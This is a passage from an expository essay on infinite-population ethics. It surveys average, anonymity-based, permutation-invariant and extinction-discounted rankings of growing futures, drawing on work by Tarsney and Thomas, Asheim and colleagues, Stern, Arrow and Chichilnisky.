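Changes that affect only finitely many people don't affect the Cesàro average. If the first trillion people in the doubling future had lives of torture instead of good lives, its average would still be 1. Overtaking ranks this future below the original one, but the average ranks the two equally. Harm to infinitely many people may also leave the average unchanged. If one person in each period of the cubic future suffers, the victims' share of the population shrinks towards zero, and so does their effect on the average.

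Ignoring gains that don't change the average is a serious defect in a guide to action, because in an infinite universe most choices probably affect finitely many people. A natural repair is to rank by the average first and break ties with another rule, such as overtaking. The ranking then counts these small gains but is no longer continuous, because an arbitrarily small rise in the average outweighs any finite loss.

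The average also doesn't rise just because there are more good lives. Early extinction ties with the steady, doubling and cubic futures because the one person who lives has welfare 1. If that person's welfare were 1.01, early extinction would be the best of the seven futures. Ranking by the average can even make adding people with positive welfare worse than adding someone with negative welfare, which philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion. In a population of 100 people at welfare 10, one extra person at −10 lowers the average to about 9.8, whereas 100 extra people at 1 lower it to 5.5.

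Pivato replies that in an infinite population the conclusion has to be about proportions. Understood this way, it implies that a world where nearly everyone has a good life and a few have terrible lives is better than one where a few have good lives and nearly everyone has a mediocre one. Pivato finds this "not obviously wrong, on reflection". This is a fair reply for worlds that are infinite anyway, but it does not explain why a future with one person should be as good as one with endless generations.

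A third objection is that the value of a new life depends on people whom it does not affect. Suppose a million people have an average welfare of 5. A child with welfare 4 would lower the average. If there are also ten million aliens at welfare 1 in a distant galaxy, the overall average is about 1.4, and the same child would raise it. The forum post *Average utilitarianism is non-local* treats this as a worse problem for the view than the Sadistic Conclusion, because nobody could decide whether to have a child without knowing what the whole universe contains. Pivato's third axiom does not prevent the problem, since it applies to changes in the welfare of a fixed list of people, not to additions to the list.

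### When most people are out of reach

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, take this dependence on distant people as their starting point. They call everyone who will exist whatever we choose the background population. Suppose that its average welfare is c. If we add some people to it, the average changes by

(sum of each added person's welfare minus c) / (number added + size of the background)

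When the background is much larger than any group we could add, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the option with the largest numerator has the highest average. That numerator is the value critical-level utilitarianism gives to the added people, with c as the critical level. In a large enough world, someone who cares only about the average will therefore make the same choices as someone who adds up each added person's welfare minus c.

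In one of Tarsney and Thomas's examples, ten billion people have welfare 1. We could raise all of them to 2, or create new people with welfare 1.5. With no background population, the first option is better on the average view however many people the second would create, because the second option's average stays below 1.5. But suppose the second option would create a hundred billion people and there is a background population with average welfare 0. By their formula, the second option is better once the background population exceeds about 4.3 billion.

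Real backgrounds are probably far larger than that. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, on the cautious assumptions that 100 billion were alive at any time and a tenth of them died each year. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10^20. If we weight each animal by its lifespan and number of cortical neurons, so that a mouse counts for less than a human, the mammals still count for about 10^13 humans, a thousand times the present human population.

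### The value of survival

On average views, human survival seems fairly unimportant, because a larger future population does not by itself raise the average. Tarsney and Thomas tested this by asking how much welfare the current generation should give up to make a catastrophe slightly less likely. They assumed a current generation of 10^10 people with average welfare 1, a background population with average welfare 0, and a 50% chance of catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, 10^17 future people will exist with average welfare 2. At their exchange rates, a one-in-a-billion reduction in the chance of catastrophe is worth the following sacrifice.

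| Size of the background | Welfare worth giving up, per person |
|---|---|
| None | 0.000000002 |
| 10^13 | 0.000004 |
| 10^20 | 0.02 |

The last figure is almost the same as for critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level of 0. With no background population, the size of the future population makes hardly any difference. With a background population of intermediate size, the importance of survival grows with the size of the background. Once the background is much larger than the future population, the importance of survival grows with the number of future people, as it does under total utilitarianism.

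The calculation favours survival only because future people are better off than the background population. If the universe contains many alien civilizations whose members have an average welfare of 3, the same future population at 2 would lower the average, and its survival would be worse the larger it was. If the background population consists mostly of wild animals with short, unpleasant lives, its average may be slightly below zero, and then adding people whose lives are slightly worse than nothing can count as an improvement. Tarsney and Thomas find these results nearly as hard to accept as the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions that average views were meant to avoid. Their argument makes the average view more favourable to survival, but also makes it depend on facts about the universe that nobody knows.

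A defender could try to exclude the background by averaging only over people whom our choices could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this abandons the aim of improving the world as a whole, and that it can set people with the same values against each other. In their example, Ann first adds either one person at welfare 0, who will be dead when Bob chooses, or one person at −1, who will still be alive. Bob then adds either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Ann adds the person at 0, Bob ignores that person and adds the one at 6, so the average from Ann's point of view is 3. If Ann adds the person at −1, Bob adds the three people at 5, and the average is 3.5. Ann therefore adds the person at −1, whose life is worse than nothing, although she and Bob would both prefer the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

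If infinitely many people are beyond our influence, no finite change affects the Cesàro average. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that when two infinite populations differ in only finitely many lives, we could compare them by the critical-level sum alone. This would give weight to finite gains, but it is an additional rule, since the average is the same in both populations. The rule also requires a definition of the background population's average, which Pivato's method could supply if growth is subexponential.

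When populations grow explosively, an average view can act like an additive one only for a limited time, because the growing population eventually outnumbers any finite background. Suppose we add the doubling and tripling futures to a background of 10^20 lives with average welfare 0. While the background dominates, the future with more total welfare has the higher average. The tripling future is ahead from period 8 to period 63. By period 64, the doubling future makes up about a sixth of all the lives so far, which raises the overall average to about 0.16. The tripling future can never raise it above 0.1, so the doubling future stays ahead from then on.

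## Rankings that ignore when and where people live

To average welfare over an infinite population, we have to count people in some order, and if the population grows explosively, the order can change the result. Under strong anonymity, the order never matters. But strong anonymity conflicts with strong Pareto, so anyone who adopts it must accept that some gains to individuals don't make a future better. Most economists who study infinite futures have kept strong Pareto and weakened anonymity. A few have kept strong anonymity and weakened Pareto, and in their rankings explosive growth has no value.

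### Why a position names nobody

Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2020), in *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being*, start from climate policy, which affects when people have children and how many they have. Different policies therefore eventually lead to different people. If both populations are infinite, we can still list each in order of birth and compare the thousandth person in one future with the thousandth in the other. But these are usually two different people who share only their place in the list. If the thousandth person is better off in one future, that doesn't mean anyone has gained, so the usual reason for accepting Pareto is missing.

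If we tried to keep Pareto by allowing any pairing of people, some futures would be both better and worse than themselves. On this rule, one future is better than another if some pairing puts at least one of its people ahead and none behind. The list 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... can be rearranged into 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., which puts one person ahead and none behind, and also into 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., which puts one person behind and none ahead.

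Asheim and colleagues also give a formal argument for strong anonymity. Suppose we can observe the welfare levels in a list but not who has them. The same list then describes many possible futures with different people in them. Any sensible ranking must count each list as just as good as itself, so all the futures it describes must be equally good. If the order in which we list the same people doesn't matter either, every rearrangement of a list must have the same value.

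The argument depends on the claim that it makes no moral difference which people exist if the welfare levels are the same. Derek Parfit called this the No Difference View. It is plausible for people whose existence depends on our choices, but less so for people already alive, whose identities we know. The 2020 argument covers only future people. *Infinite Population Utilitarian Criteria* (Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber 2022) extends strong anonymity to everyone by adding the principle that present and future people deserve equal treatment.

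### Whose welfare still counts

Without strong Pareto, a ranking can still count some gains to individuals. To find out how many, Asheim and colleagues combined strong anonymity with four other axioms, for lists in which welfare has an upper and a lower limit:

1. Raising some people's welfare without lowering anyone's never makes a future worse.
2. The ranking is continuous, under the measure of distance that looks at the largest gap in any one position.
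3. There is some rate, however low, at which taking welfare from a better-off person to benefit a worse-off one never makes a future worse. For example, the better-off person might lose one unit for every thousand that the other gains.
4. If adding one person at some welfare level is acceptable, so is adding infinitely many people at that level, and the same holds for "unacceptable".

Their results depend on the limit inferior of a list, or its long-run floor, which is the lowest level that infinitely many people are at or arbitrarily close to. The floor of 1, 0, 1, 0, ... is 0. If one person is at 0 and everyone else is at 1, the floor is 1, because one person is not enough to lower it.

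Under these axioms, raising one person's welfare can improve a future only if that person starts below the floor, so all but finitely many other people must be better off by some margin. If everyone has welfare 1, raising one person to 100 makes no difference.

The proof starts with a future that has infinitely many people at 0, infinitely many at 1 and one person at 0.3. By the first axiom, raising that person to 0.7 makes the future no worse. The original list can also be rearranged. The first 1 moves to where the 0.3 was, and each later 1 moves to where the previous 1 was. The 0.3 moves to where the first 0 was, and each 0 moves to where the next 0 was. The rearranged list then has a 1 where the improved list has 0.7, a 0.3 where the improved list has a 0, and the same entries everywhere else, so it is at least as good as the improved list. But by strong anonymity it is exactly as good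 as the original, so raising the person from 0.3 to 0.7 did not make the future better.

Continuity extends this to levels that people approach without reaching. Suppose we add a person at 1 to the list 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, .... We can put the new person in the thousandth place and move everyone from there on down one, which changes no entry by more than a thousandth. Choosing a later place makes the changes smaller still, so by continuity the addition makes no difference.

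These steps don't settle whether raising someone above everyone else is an improvement. The third axiom implies that it isn't. Suppose that infinitely many people are at 0 and infinitely many at 1, and that the axiom's rate is one unit per thousand. Lower one person from 1 to 0 and raise another from 1 to 1.001. By the third axiom, this is no improvement. By the earlier steps, restoring the first person to 1 makes no difference, so the second person has gained a thousandth of a unit and the future is no better. After 99,000 repetitions, that person is at 100 and the future is still no better. Applying continuity again covers futures in which everyone starts at the same level.

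The fourth axiom extends the result to gains for infinitely many people. The lists 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... are then both exactly as good as a list of all zeros. Every entry in the second list is above zero, so these rankings violate even weak Pareto.

One way to avoid that violation is to restrict the possible welfare levels. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, constructed a function that no rearrangement affects and that satisfies a condition close to weak Pareto. Such a function exists exactly when the possible levels contain no set ordered like the integers, with neither a lowest nor a highest member. So a scale with finitely many levels works, but one that includes every number between 0 and 1 does not.

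### Why extra people never help

The second main result is that adding people to an infinite population never makes a future better. Asheim and colleagues explain it with David Hilbert's imaginary hotel, which has infinitely many rooms, all occupied. The hotel can always take another guest by moving everyone up one room. If every guest has wellbeing 1 and someone with wellbeing 5 arrives, the list of wellbeing levels becomes 5, 1, 1, 1, and so on. Raising the original first guest from 1 to 5 would produce the same list, and that gain has no value.

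The general proof first adds the newcomer exactly at the floor, which makes no difference, by the continuity argument. Raising that person above the floor makes no difference either, and lowering them can't be an improvement. The fourth axiom then extends the result to infinitely many newcomers.

Adding people at or above the floor is neutral, so the paper exaggerates slightly when it describes new guests as "invariably unwelcome". Adding people below the floor can make a future worse even if their lives are good. For example, adding someone at 0.5 to a population at 1 is a loss in any ranking that counts every gain below the floor. The floor therefore works like a critical level, except that lives above it add nothing. The zero point of the welfare scale does not affect the ranking.

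### Three rankings for infinite populations

The axioms limit which gains can count but don't determine how to weigh them. The simplest ranking that fits them, maximin, compares futures only by their lowest welfare level. Three rankings that are more sensitive than maximin start by listing only the welfare levels below each future's floor, from lowest to highest. If only finitely many people are below the floor, the floor value repeats for the rest of the list, so 5, 0, 1, 1, 1, ..., whose floor is 1, becomes 0, 1, 1, 1, ....

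The first ranking applies leximin to the rewritten lists. Asheim and Zuber (2013), in *A complete and strongly anonymous leximin relation on infinite streams*, show that this version can compare any two lists with bounded welfare. It is also easy to state, unlike any complete ranking that satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto. It can disagree with leximin applied at ever later cut-off dates. At every cut-off, the list 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... has a higher minimum than 0, 1, 1, 1, ..., so the cut-off version ranks it higher. Asheim and Zuber's version ranks 0, 1, 1, 1, ... higher, because welfare in the other list falls towards a floor of 0.

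Rank-discounted utilitarianism, which Zuber and Asheim proposed in *Justifying social discounting* (2012), gives the most weight to the worst-off person and less to each person further up. If the floor is f and the shortfalls below it are s1, s2, s3, ..., starting with the largest, then in the simplest version

value = f − (1 − β) × (s1 + βs2 + β²s3 + ...)

where β is a number between 0 and 1. If welfare rises over time, the earliest people are the worst off, and the formula gives the same ranking as ordinary discounting. But later people then get less weight because they are better off, not because they live later. The weights no longer follow the order of birth if welfare falls.

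The third ranking, from Asheim and colleagues' 2022 paper, adds up the undiscounted differences between two rewritten lists. It ranks the two futures only if the total is the same whatever the order of addition, so it is incomplete. The sum resembles Ramsey's total shortfall from Bliss, with the floor in place of Bliss.

The three rankings can disagree about how to trade one large shortfall against several smaller ones:

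| Ranking | One person at 0, the rest at 1 | Three people at 0.5, the rest at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | Worse | Better |
| Rank-discounted, β = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5625 |
| Rank-discounted, β = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8645 |
| Undiscounted sum | Total shortfall 1 | Total shortfall 1.5 |

With rank discounting, the second future is better if β is below about 0.62. Asheim and Zuber proved that the ranking approaches leximin as β approaches 0. As β approaches 1, the ranking agrees with the undiscounted sum whenever that sum ranks two futures.

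A ranking that violates the Pareto principle need not lead to wasteful policies. Asheim and colleagues applied the undiscounted sum to a growth model like Ramsey's. If the economy starts with no more capital than the highest sustainable standard of living requires, a best path exists, welfare never falls along it, and no one could gain without someone else losing. But if it starts with more, the ranking treats letting the first generation consume the surplus and leaving it unused as equally good.

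### Growth without value

These theorems need welfare to be bounded. The totals per period in a growing future are not, but the welfare levels of individual people are. With people as the positions, and one person per period in the steady future, the examples look like this:

| Future | Welfare levels | Long-run floor |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, doubling, delayed doubling, cubic | Infinitely many people at 1 | 1 |
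| Tripling | Infinitely many people at 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mixed doubling | Infinitely many people at 1 and at −1 | −1 |
| Early extinction | One person at 1 | None, since the population is finite |

The first four futures tie because they have the same list, 1, 1, 1, .... The tripling future is worse than these, and the mixed doubling future is worse still. Under all four axioms, the mixed doubling future is exactly as good as one in which every life is worth −1. The theory does not cover early extinction, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know how much it matters whether civilization survives.

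Overtaking uses cut-off dates, but these rankings don't, so explosive growth affects only how soon the people in the list are born, not what the list contains. For the same reason, a delay doesn't make a future worse. Asheim and colleagues conclude that slower population growth is preferable if it allows higher welfare, and that a large population at any one time has no value in itself. Their rankings therefore avoid the repugnant conclusion that overtaking reaches about the tripling future.

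Growth also cannot make up for bad lives. Suppose one person in each generation of the doubling future had a welfare of 0.1. In the twentieth generation, that would be one person in 524,288, and average welfare over the whole future would still be 1. But the floor would fall to 0.1, and the doubling future would only tie with the tripling future.

Finitely many bad lives don't lower the floor, but the three rankings treat them differently. Leximin would rank the doubling future below the tripling future if even one person in the doubling future were at 0. Rank discounting with β = 0.9 would do so once 22 people were at 0. The undiscounted sum would not do so for any finite number of people at 0.

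### The added good life

The result about extra people is hardest to accept when adding them harms nobody. Suppose everyone is at 1 and we could add a person at 100 without affecting anyone else. Under these rankings, that life adds no value, and neither do infinitely many such lives. Similarly, if infinitely many people are at 0 in any case, lowering someone from 100 to 0 does not make the future worse.

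Lauwers (2011), in *Strong anonymity and infinite streams*, raises a similar objection about generations. In one future, almost every generation has a welfare of a million, and only generations 10, 100, 1,000 and so on have a welfare of about 1 or less. The other future reverses this, so that only generations 10, 100, 1,000 and so on are at a million. Both futures contain the same welfare levels, so strong anonymity makes them equally good. If we then raise the third generation of the poorer future from 0.75 to 0.76, rank discounting ranks that future above the richer one.

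Lauwers would instead weight each recurring welfare level by the share of generations near it, which leads back towards averages. But Lauwers limits the objection to generations, which have a natural order. In an unordered collection of people, the share at each level depends on how we list them, so it doesn't matter in the same way.

Asheim and colleagues build on this limitation to defend strong anonymity. They accept that such ties are hard to defend if the same people exist in both futures, and that the result about extra people might then count as further evidence against the axiom. They think the objection is weaker if the futures contain different numbers of people, because nothing then links a position in one list to a position in the other. They also point out that adding a person doesn't make an infinite population larger, but this doesn't explain why raising an existing person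 from 1 to 100 has no value.

Asheim and Zuber suggest that, if we give extreme priority to the worse off, it may be reasonable to ignore someone who is better off than infinitely many others. But priority is a reason to favour the worse off when interests conflict. In a finite population, even leximin counts a gain to the best-off person as an improvement if nobody else loses.

Asheim and colleagues (2022) give a more practical defence, that the floor will often be the highest welfare that society can sustain. In a productive economy that treats generations equally, welfare rises towards that level, so few or no people are above it. This makes the rankings usable in standard growth models. The defence doesn't help with futures in which there will always be some people with bad lives, where the rankings ignore nearly everyone else.

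### Applying the same rearrangement to both futures

A weaker kind of impartiality allows an added good life to count as an improvement again. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, require only that the ranking of two futures stay the same when we rearrange both in the same way. This condition, permutation invariance, is compatible with strong Pareto because, unlike strong anonymity, it does not let us rearrange one future and leave the other alone. It also rules out overtaking and catching-up, which depend on the order in which we count people.

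Permutation invariance and strong Pareto together rule out a complete ranking. The proof, which Goodman and Lederman credit to Askell (2018), compares future A, in which odd-numbered people are at welfare level 1 and even-numbered people at 0, with its mirror image, B. Swapping each odd-numbered person with the next even-numbered one turns each future into the other, so neither can be better. Suppose they are equally good. If every second person at 1 in A is lowered to 0, the resulting future, C, is worse than A by strong Pareto, and therefore worse than B. But C still has infinitely many people at 1, and another rearrangement exchanges it with B. B would then also be worse than C, which is a contradiction. A and B therefore cannot be ranked against each other.

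Goodman and Lederman then asked how many comparisons remain possible. They added an axiom that blending both futures with a third, person by person and in the same proportions, never reverses their ranking. This axiom excludes some egalitarian views. If each future contains only finitely many welfare levels, the ranking that compares the most pairs under these axioms adds up each person's gain or loss. It ranks two futures only if the number of people who lose, or the number who gain, is finite. Without the blending axiom, or with infinitely many welfare levels in a future, other rankings can compare more pairs.

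This approach requires knowing who exists in each future. If the same people live the same lives in the doubling and delayed doubling futures, the two are equally good. If the doubling and tripling futures contain the same people, the doubling future is better for everyone. But suppose the tripling future contains everyone from the doubling future plus infinitely many others, and we count non-existence as a welfare of 0. Then infinitely many people gain and infinitely many lose, so this approach doesn't rank the two futures. Still counting non-existence as 0, adding one person with a welfare of 100 makes a future better if nobody else is affected. But if a policy eventually changes the identity of everyone born, as climate policy probably does, it replaces infinitely many people with infinitely many others, and permutation invariance leaves the policy unranked.

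## Discounting only for the chance of extinction

The rankings so far compare futures as though each were certain to happen. But an asteroid, a supervolcano or the slow brightening of the sun could end human life, so later generations are less likely to exist than earlier ones. Discounting for that risk alone means weighting each generation's welfare by the probability that the generation will exist, with no further discount for coming later.

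The best-known use of this method is the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern wrote for the British government in 2006. Stern discounted welfare by 0.1% a year, solely to allow for the chance of extinction. At that rate, someone born in a thousand years counts 37% as much as someone alive now. He discounted money at a higher rate, about 1.4% a year, because he also expected later generations to be richer.

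### Equal treatment for everyone who exists

Stern later defended this approach with Chichilnisky and Hammond in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting* (2020). The paper starts from a thought experiment by William Vickrey and John Harsanyi, in which we choose a policy as if we had an equal chance of becoming each person it affects. With n people, each chance is 1/n, and the best policy has the highest average expected welfare. With infinitely many people, no such lottery exists, because the chances must add up to 1, and equal chances would add up to infinity if they were positive or to zero if each were zero.

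Peter Hammond and his co-authors make the chances equal on the condition that the person exists. Suppose that one person lives in each period and the hazard rate, the chance that civilization ends in a given period, is 50%. The first person exists for certain, the second with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/4, and so on. These probabilities add up to 2, so we halve them to get the chances of becoming each person, which are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Dividing each person's chance by the probability that they exist gives 1/2 every time. Choosing the best policy for someone in this lottery means maximizing

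p1 × u1 + p2 × u2 + p3 × u3 + ...

where p is the probability that a generation exists and u is its total welfare if it does. In a longer version of the argument, Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, describe this as treating people equally "contingent on their existence". A larger generation has more weight, in proportion to its size.

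Calculating expected total welfare gives the same formula without the lottery, but the lottery shows that the formula also meets a standard of fairness. The weights apply only to plans, whose outcomes are uncertain. If we knew that civilization would last exactly ten periods, the future's value would be the unweighted sum of welfare in those periods, and swapping the welfare of two generations would leave it unchanged. Basu and Mitra's impossibility theorem does not apply, because civilization ends in every possible outcome.

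The argument requires the expected number of people who will ever live to be finite, since otherwise the lottery does not exist. It also requires an upper and a lower limit on the utility of a single life, with non-existence at zero. The sum then can never exceed the highest possible utility multiplied by the expected population. Without such limits, a gamble offering ever better lives at ever smaller probabilities could have infinite expected value. The limits apply to each life and not to the total, so an extra happy life adds the same amount however many others exist.

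This approach also assumes that the hazard comes from background risks that human action hardly affects. That assumption suits asteroids better than policies meant to prevent extinction. But Chichilnisky and colleagues also let policies determine how many people each generation contains, and they assign a utility of zero to someone who never exists. A policy that risks extinction can therefore count as a gamble between a continuing population and a series of empty generations. To cover such gambles in general, Chichilnisky and colleagues need a single ceiling on expected population for all the options, because a gamble over larger and larger populations could make the sum infinite again.

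### Arrow's case for pure time discounting

Hammond developed the argument partly in reply to Kenneth Arrow, with whom he discussed discounting over lunches at Stanford. In his lecture *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995), Arrow agreed that treating all generations alike is a reasonable moral demand, but concluded that people must accept some pure time discounting. He credited Koopmans with a "crushing answer" to those who refuse to discount.

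Arrow illustrated that answer with an investment that only the first generation can make. Each unit it gives up produces a small gain for every later generation, forever. If all generations count equally, infinitely many small gains outweigh any loss, so however much the first generation invests, it should invest more. Extinction discounting avoids this conclusion. With a 0.1% chance of extinction per period, a gain of one unit in every later period has an expected value of 999 units, so giving up one unit of welfare is worthwhile only if each later generation gains more than about a thousandth of a unit.

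Hammond and his co-authors point out that Koopmans's result concerns rankings of every possible infinite stream. If we consider only futures with a finite expected population and limited individual utility, a complete and continuous ranking exists that counts every gain. They add that Koopmans began by studying impatient consumers, not fairness between generations. This history doesn't weaken the theorem, because the mathematics is the same in both cases.

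Arrow's other argument, that equal treatment requires too much saving, is harder to answer in this way. In his model, capital always earns the same return r, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Without discounting, the best share of income to save is 1/θ, which is two thirds if θ is 1.5. If we discount welfare at a rate ρ, the same model gives

share saved = (1 − ρ/r) / θ

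With a return of 5%, Stern's rate of 0.1% lowers the share only from 67% to 65%. But Arrow's own tentative figure for pure time preference, about 1%, lowers it only to 53%, and reaching 20% would take a rate of 3.5%. So the objection counts against Arrow's rate almost as much as against Stern's. The high share more likely comes from assuming that returns never fall, however much capital people accumulate.

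Chichilnisky and colleagues reply by citing Geir Asheim and Wolfgang Buchholz, who showed that equal weights need not favour heavy saving. Under a condition on technology, any efficient path along which consumption never falls is the best undiscounted path for some utility function. They also argue that cheaper wind and solar power, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, have reduced the sacrifices that climate policy requires. This second argument applies to climate policy but not to saving in general. Arrow himself wrote in 2007 that the case for limiting carbon dioxide was strong enough not to depend on the rate of pure time preference.

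Arrow derived a positive discount rate by assuming that each generation gives its own welfare extra weight but weights all later generations equally. Each generation controls only its own saving, so saving becomes a game between generations, and in simple models they save about as much as a single planner would at some constant discount rate. But this partiality does not make the sum of welfare finite, because each generation still gives equal weight to infinitely many successors.

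In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen defends a related idea, "discounting for kinship", against Parfit's objections. He finds several apparent limitations in the idea but argues that they largely disappear when a decision concerns the global community as a whole.

### How much growth a hazard can offset

If the population multiplies by g each period and the hazard is h, expected welfare changes by a factor of (1 − h) × g each period. As with ordinary discounting, the sum is finite only if this product is below 1, so h must exceed 1 − 1/g.

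For a population that grows by 2% a year, that means a hazard above 1.96% a year. At Stern's 0.1%, expected welfare still grows by about 1.9% a year. Civilization has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, but if it does, the population will be about 400 million times its starting size. Expected welfare in year 1,000 is therefore about 146 million times its starting level. Total welfare averaged over all possible histories is infinite, even though extinction is certain eventually and each history contains finitely many people.

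If the population doubles each period, expected total welfare is finite only when the hazard, the chance of extinction in each period, is above one half. If it triples, the hazard must be above two thirds. If the periods are years, a hazard above one half means civilization has less than a one in a thousand chance of lasting another ten years. The table shows the expected welfare of the example futures at two hazard rates, treating the first period as certain.

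| Future | Hazard of 0.1% | Hazard of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic | About 6 trillion | 9.5 |
| Steady | 1,000 | 1.4 |
| Early extinction | 1 | 1 |
| Doubling | Infinite | 2.5 |
| Tripling | Infinite | 1 |
| Delayed doubling | Infinite | 0.75 |
| Mixed doubling | Undefined | 0.6 |

At a hazard of 67%, the tripling future moves ahead of the doubling future, as it did under ordinary discounting at d = 0.33. But the hazard is a question of fact, unlike the arbitrary choice of d.

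Exponential population growth is the main difficulty. If the population eventually levels off, or grows only as the cube of time, any extinction hazard that stays above a fixed positive level is enough to keep the expected total finite. Chichilnisky and colleagues also allow exponential growth, provided the probability of extinction approaches 1 fast enough to outweigh it.

### When nobody knows the hazard

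Even a steady population can have an infinite expected total. If the hazard is 1/2 in the first period, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, civilization survives T periods with probability 1/(T + 1). Extinction is certain in the long run, but civilization's expected duration is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which is infinite.

Ord points out that the same thing can happen when the hazard is constant but unknown. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1% a year. There is a one-half chance that it lies between 0.5% and 1%, in which case civilization lasts at least 100 years on average, and this contributes at least 50 years to the expected duration. There is a one-quarter chance that it lies between 0.25% and 0.5%, in which case the average is at least 200 years, and this contributes at least another 50. Each further halving of the range halves the probability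 and doubles the minimum average, so it also adds at least 50 years. The halving can continue forever, so the expected duration is infinite.

Using the average hazard of 0.5% would understate the chance of long survival. A known hazard of 0.5% gives civilization a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years, whereas the unknown hazard gives it about 10%. Surviving that long would be evidence that the hazard was always low, so the right discount rate falls over time, from 0.5% in the first year to about 0.1% after a thousand years and 0.01% after ten thousand.

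For a steady population, the expected duration approaches infinity very slowly as the minimum possible hazard falls. If we were certain that the hazard was at least one in 100,000 a year, the expected duration would be about 690 years, and lowering that minimum tenfold would add only 230. The problem is much worse for a growing population. If the population grows by 2% a year forever, even a one-in-a-billion chance that the hazard is a constant 1% makes expected welfare infinite. We can still compare the running totals of expected welfare, as overtaking does, but even with the extinction weights we need a way to rank infinite streams.

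### Sustainable preferences

The weights also fail to give a finite sum if there is any chance, however small, that civilization never ends. The economist Graciela Chichilnisky has proposed a type of ranking that could cover this case. Chichilnisky, in *What Is Sustainable Development?*, objects both to rankings that ignore the distant future and to rankings that ignore everything else, and rules them out with two axioms:

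1. No dictatorship of the present. Under a dictatorship of the present, whenever one future ranks above another, there is a date after which no change to later generations could reverse the ranking.
2. No dictatorship of the future. Under a dictatorship of the future, whenever one future ranks above another, there is a date before which no change to earlier generations could reverse the ranking.

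Discounted sums violate the first axiom if welfare in each period stays between fixed limits, such as 0 and 1. At a discount of 0.1%, all the welfare possible after period 6,905 adds up to less than one unit, so one good period now outweighs anything that could happen after that. This looks like neglect if the discount reflects a preference, but it is easier to accept if the discount measures the risk of extinction, since civilization then has only one chance in a thousand of lasting that long. Long-run averages violate the second axiom, because the welfare of any finite number of generations has no effect on them.

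A sustainable preference satisfies both axioms, gives every stream a real number and counts every gain. Chichilnisky proved that such rankings exist and that, if they are also continuous and linear in welfare, they all have the form

value = λ1 × u1 + λ2 × u2 + λ3 × u3 + ... + φ(u)

The weights λ are positive and have a finite sum, as in discounting. The last term, φ, depends only on the stream's long-run behaviour. If welfare settles at some level, φ is proportional to that level. If welfare never settles, one option is a mixture of the lowest and highest levels to which it keeps returning. This option satisfies the axioms, but the theorem doesn't cover it because it isn't linear.

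Chichilnisky and colleagues suggest reading the formula as an expected value. The discounted sum covers the possibility that extinction comes at a finite date, and the last term gives the value of the future if civilization lasts forever. This explains why a ranking might contain both terms. But this reading assumes that an endless future has a finite value, which is the point in dispute, since even a tiny probability of lasting forever makes the expected number of people infinite.

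Sustainable preferences cannot treat generations equally either. They assign real numbers and satisfy strong Pareto, so by Basu and Mitra's theorem they violate finite anonymity. There may also be no best plan. For a renewable resource such as a forest, Chichilnisky reports that a best plan exists only if the discount rate falls towards zero. At a constant rate, society always gains by using the forest heavily for one more year before letting it recover, which is the same problem as the postponed splurge.

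Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden proposed a recursive variant in 2012 that also satisfies the two axioms. It calculates a future's value from the present generation's welfare and the value of everything after it. If the present generation's welfare is below that later value, the two are combined as in ordinary discounting. If it is above, the present gets no weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, the stream 0.5, 1, 1, 1, ... is worth 0.95, but 2, 1, 1, 1, ... is worth only 1, the same as 1, 1, 1, .... The variant therefore prevents gains to a richer present from outweighing losses to later generations, but it violates strong Pareto.

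### Why explosive growth falls outside the theory

Chichilnisky considers only streams in which welfare stays between 0 and 1. She sets population growth aside, suggesting that including it would change the results little, but acknowledges in a footnote that growth and utilitarian analysis make an "explosive mix". In the doubling future, total welfare per period grows without limit, so the last term of the formula has no finite value. Making the weights λ shrink faster does not fix that term. Nor does it fully fix the discounted sum, because for any weights, some stream grows fast enough to make the sum infinite. The recursive variant has the same problem. In a stream that always rises, the present is always worse off than the future, so the variant reduces to ordinary discounting.

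Measuring welfare per person keeps the streams within limits. The next table gives the discounted part 90% of the weight and the long-run part 10%. Each period in the discounted part has 0.9 times the weight of the one before, and these weights add up to 1 before the 90% applies. Empty periods count as 0, and the long-run level of the mixed doubling future is 0, the midpoint between 1 and −1.

| Future | Average welfare in each period | Value |
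|---|---|---|
| Steady, doubling, cubic | 1, 1, 1, 1, ... | 1 |
| Delayed doubling | 0, 1, 1, 1, ... | 0.91 |
| Tripling | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, ... | 0.10 |
| Early extinction | 1, 0, 0, 0, ... | 0.09 |
| Mixed doubling | 1, −1, 1, −1, ... | 0.05 |

Every future now has a finite value, but the number of people no longer matters. The doubling future is no better than the steady one, although it eventually contains far more good lives. As in Koopmans's model, each person counts for less the larger their generation is. The tripling future, with endless generations of people whose lives are worth living, is barely better than early extinction. If the weights fell by 12% a period instead of 10%, early extinction would be better.

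The 2020 version of the formula avoids part of this problem. Its discounted part adds up every person's welfare, and only its long-run term uses welfare per person, so larger generations again count for more. But the discounted number of people must then be finite, so in the doubling future the weights must fall by more than half each period.

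## Adding up welfare across space as well as time

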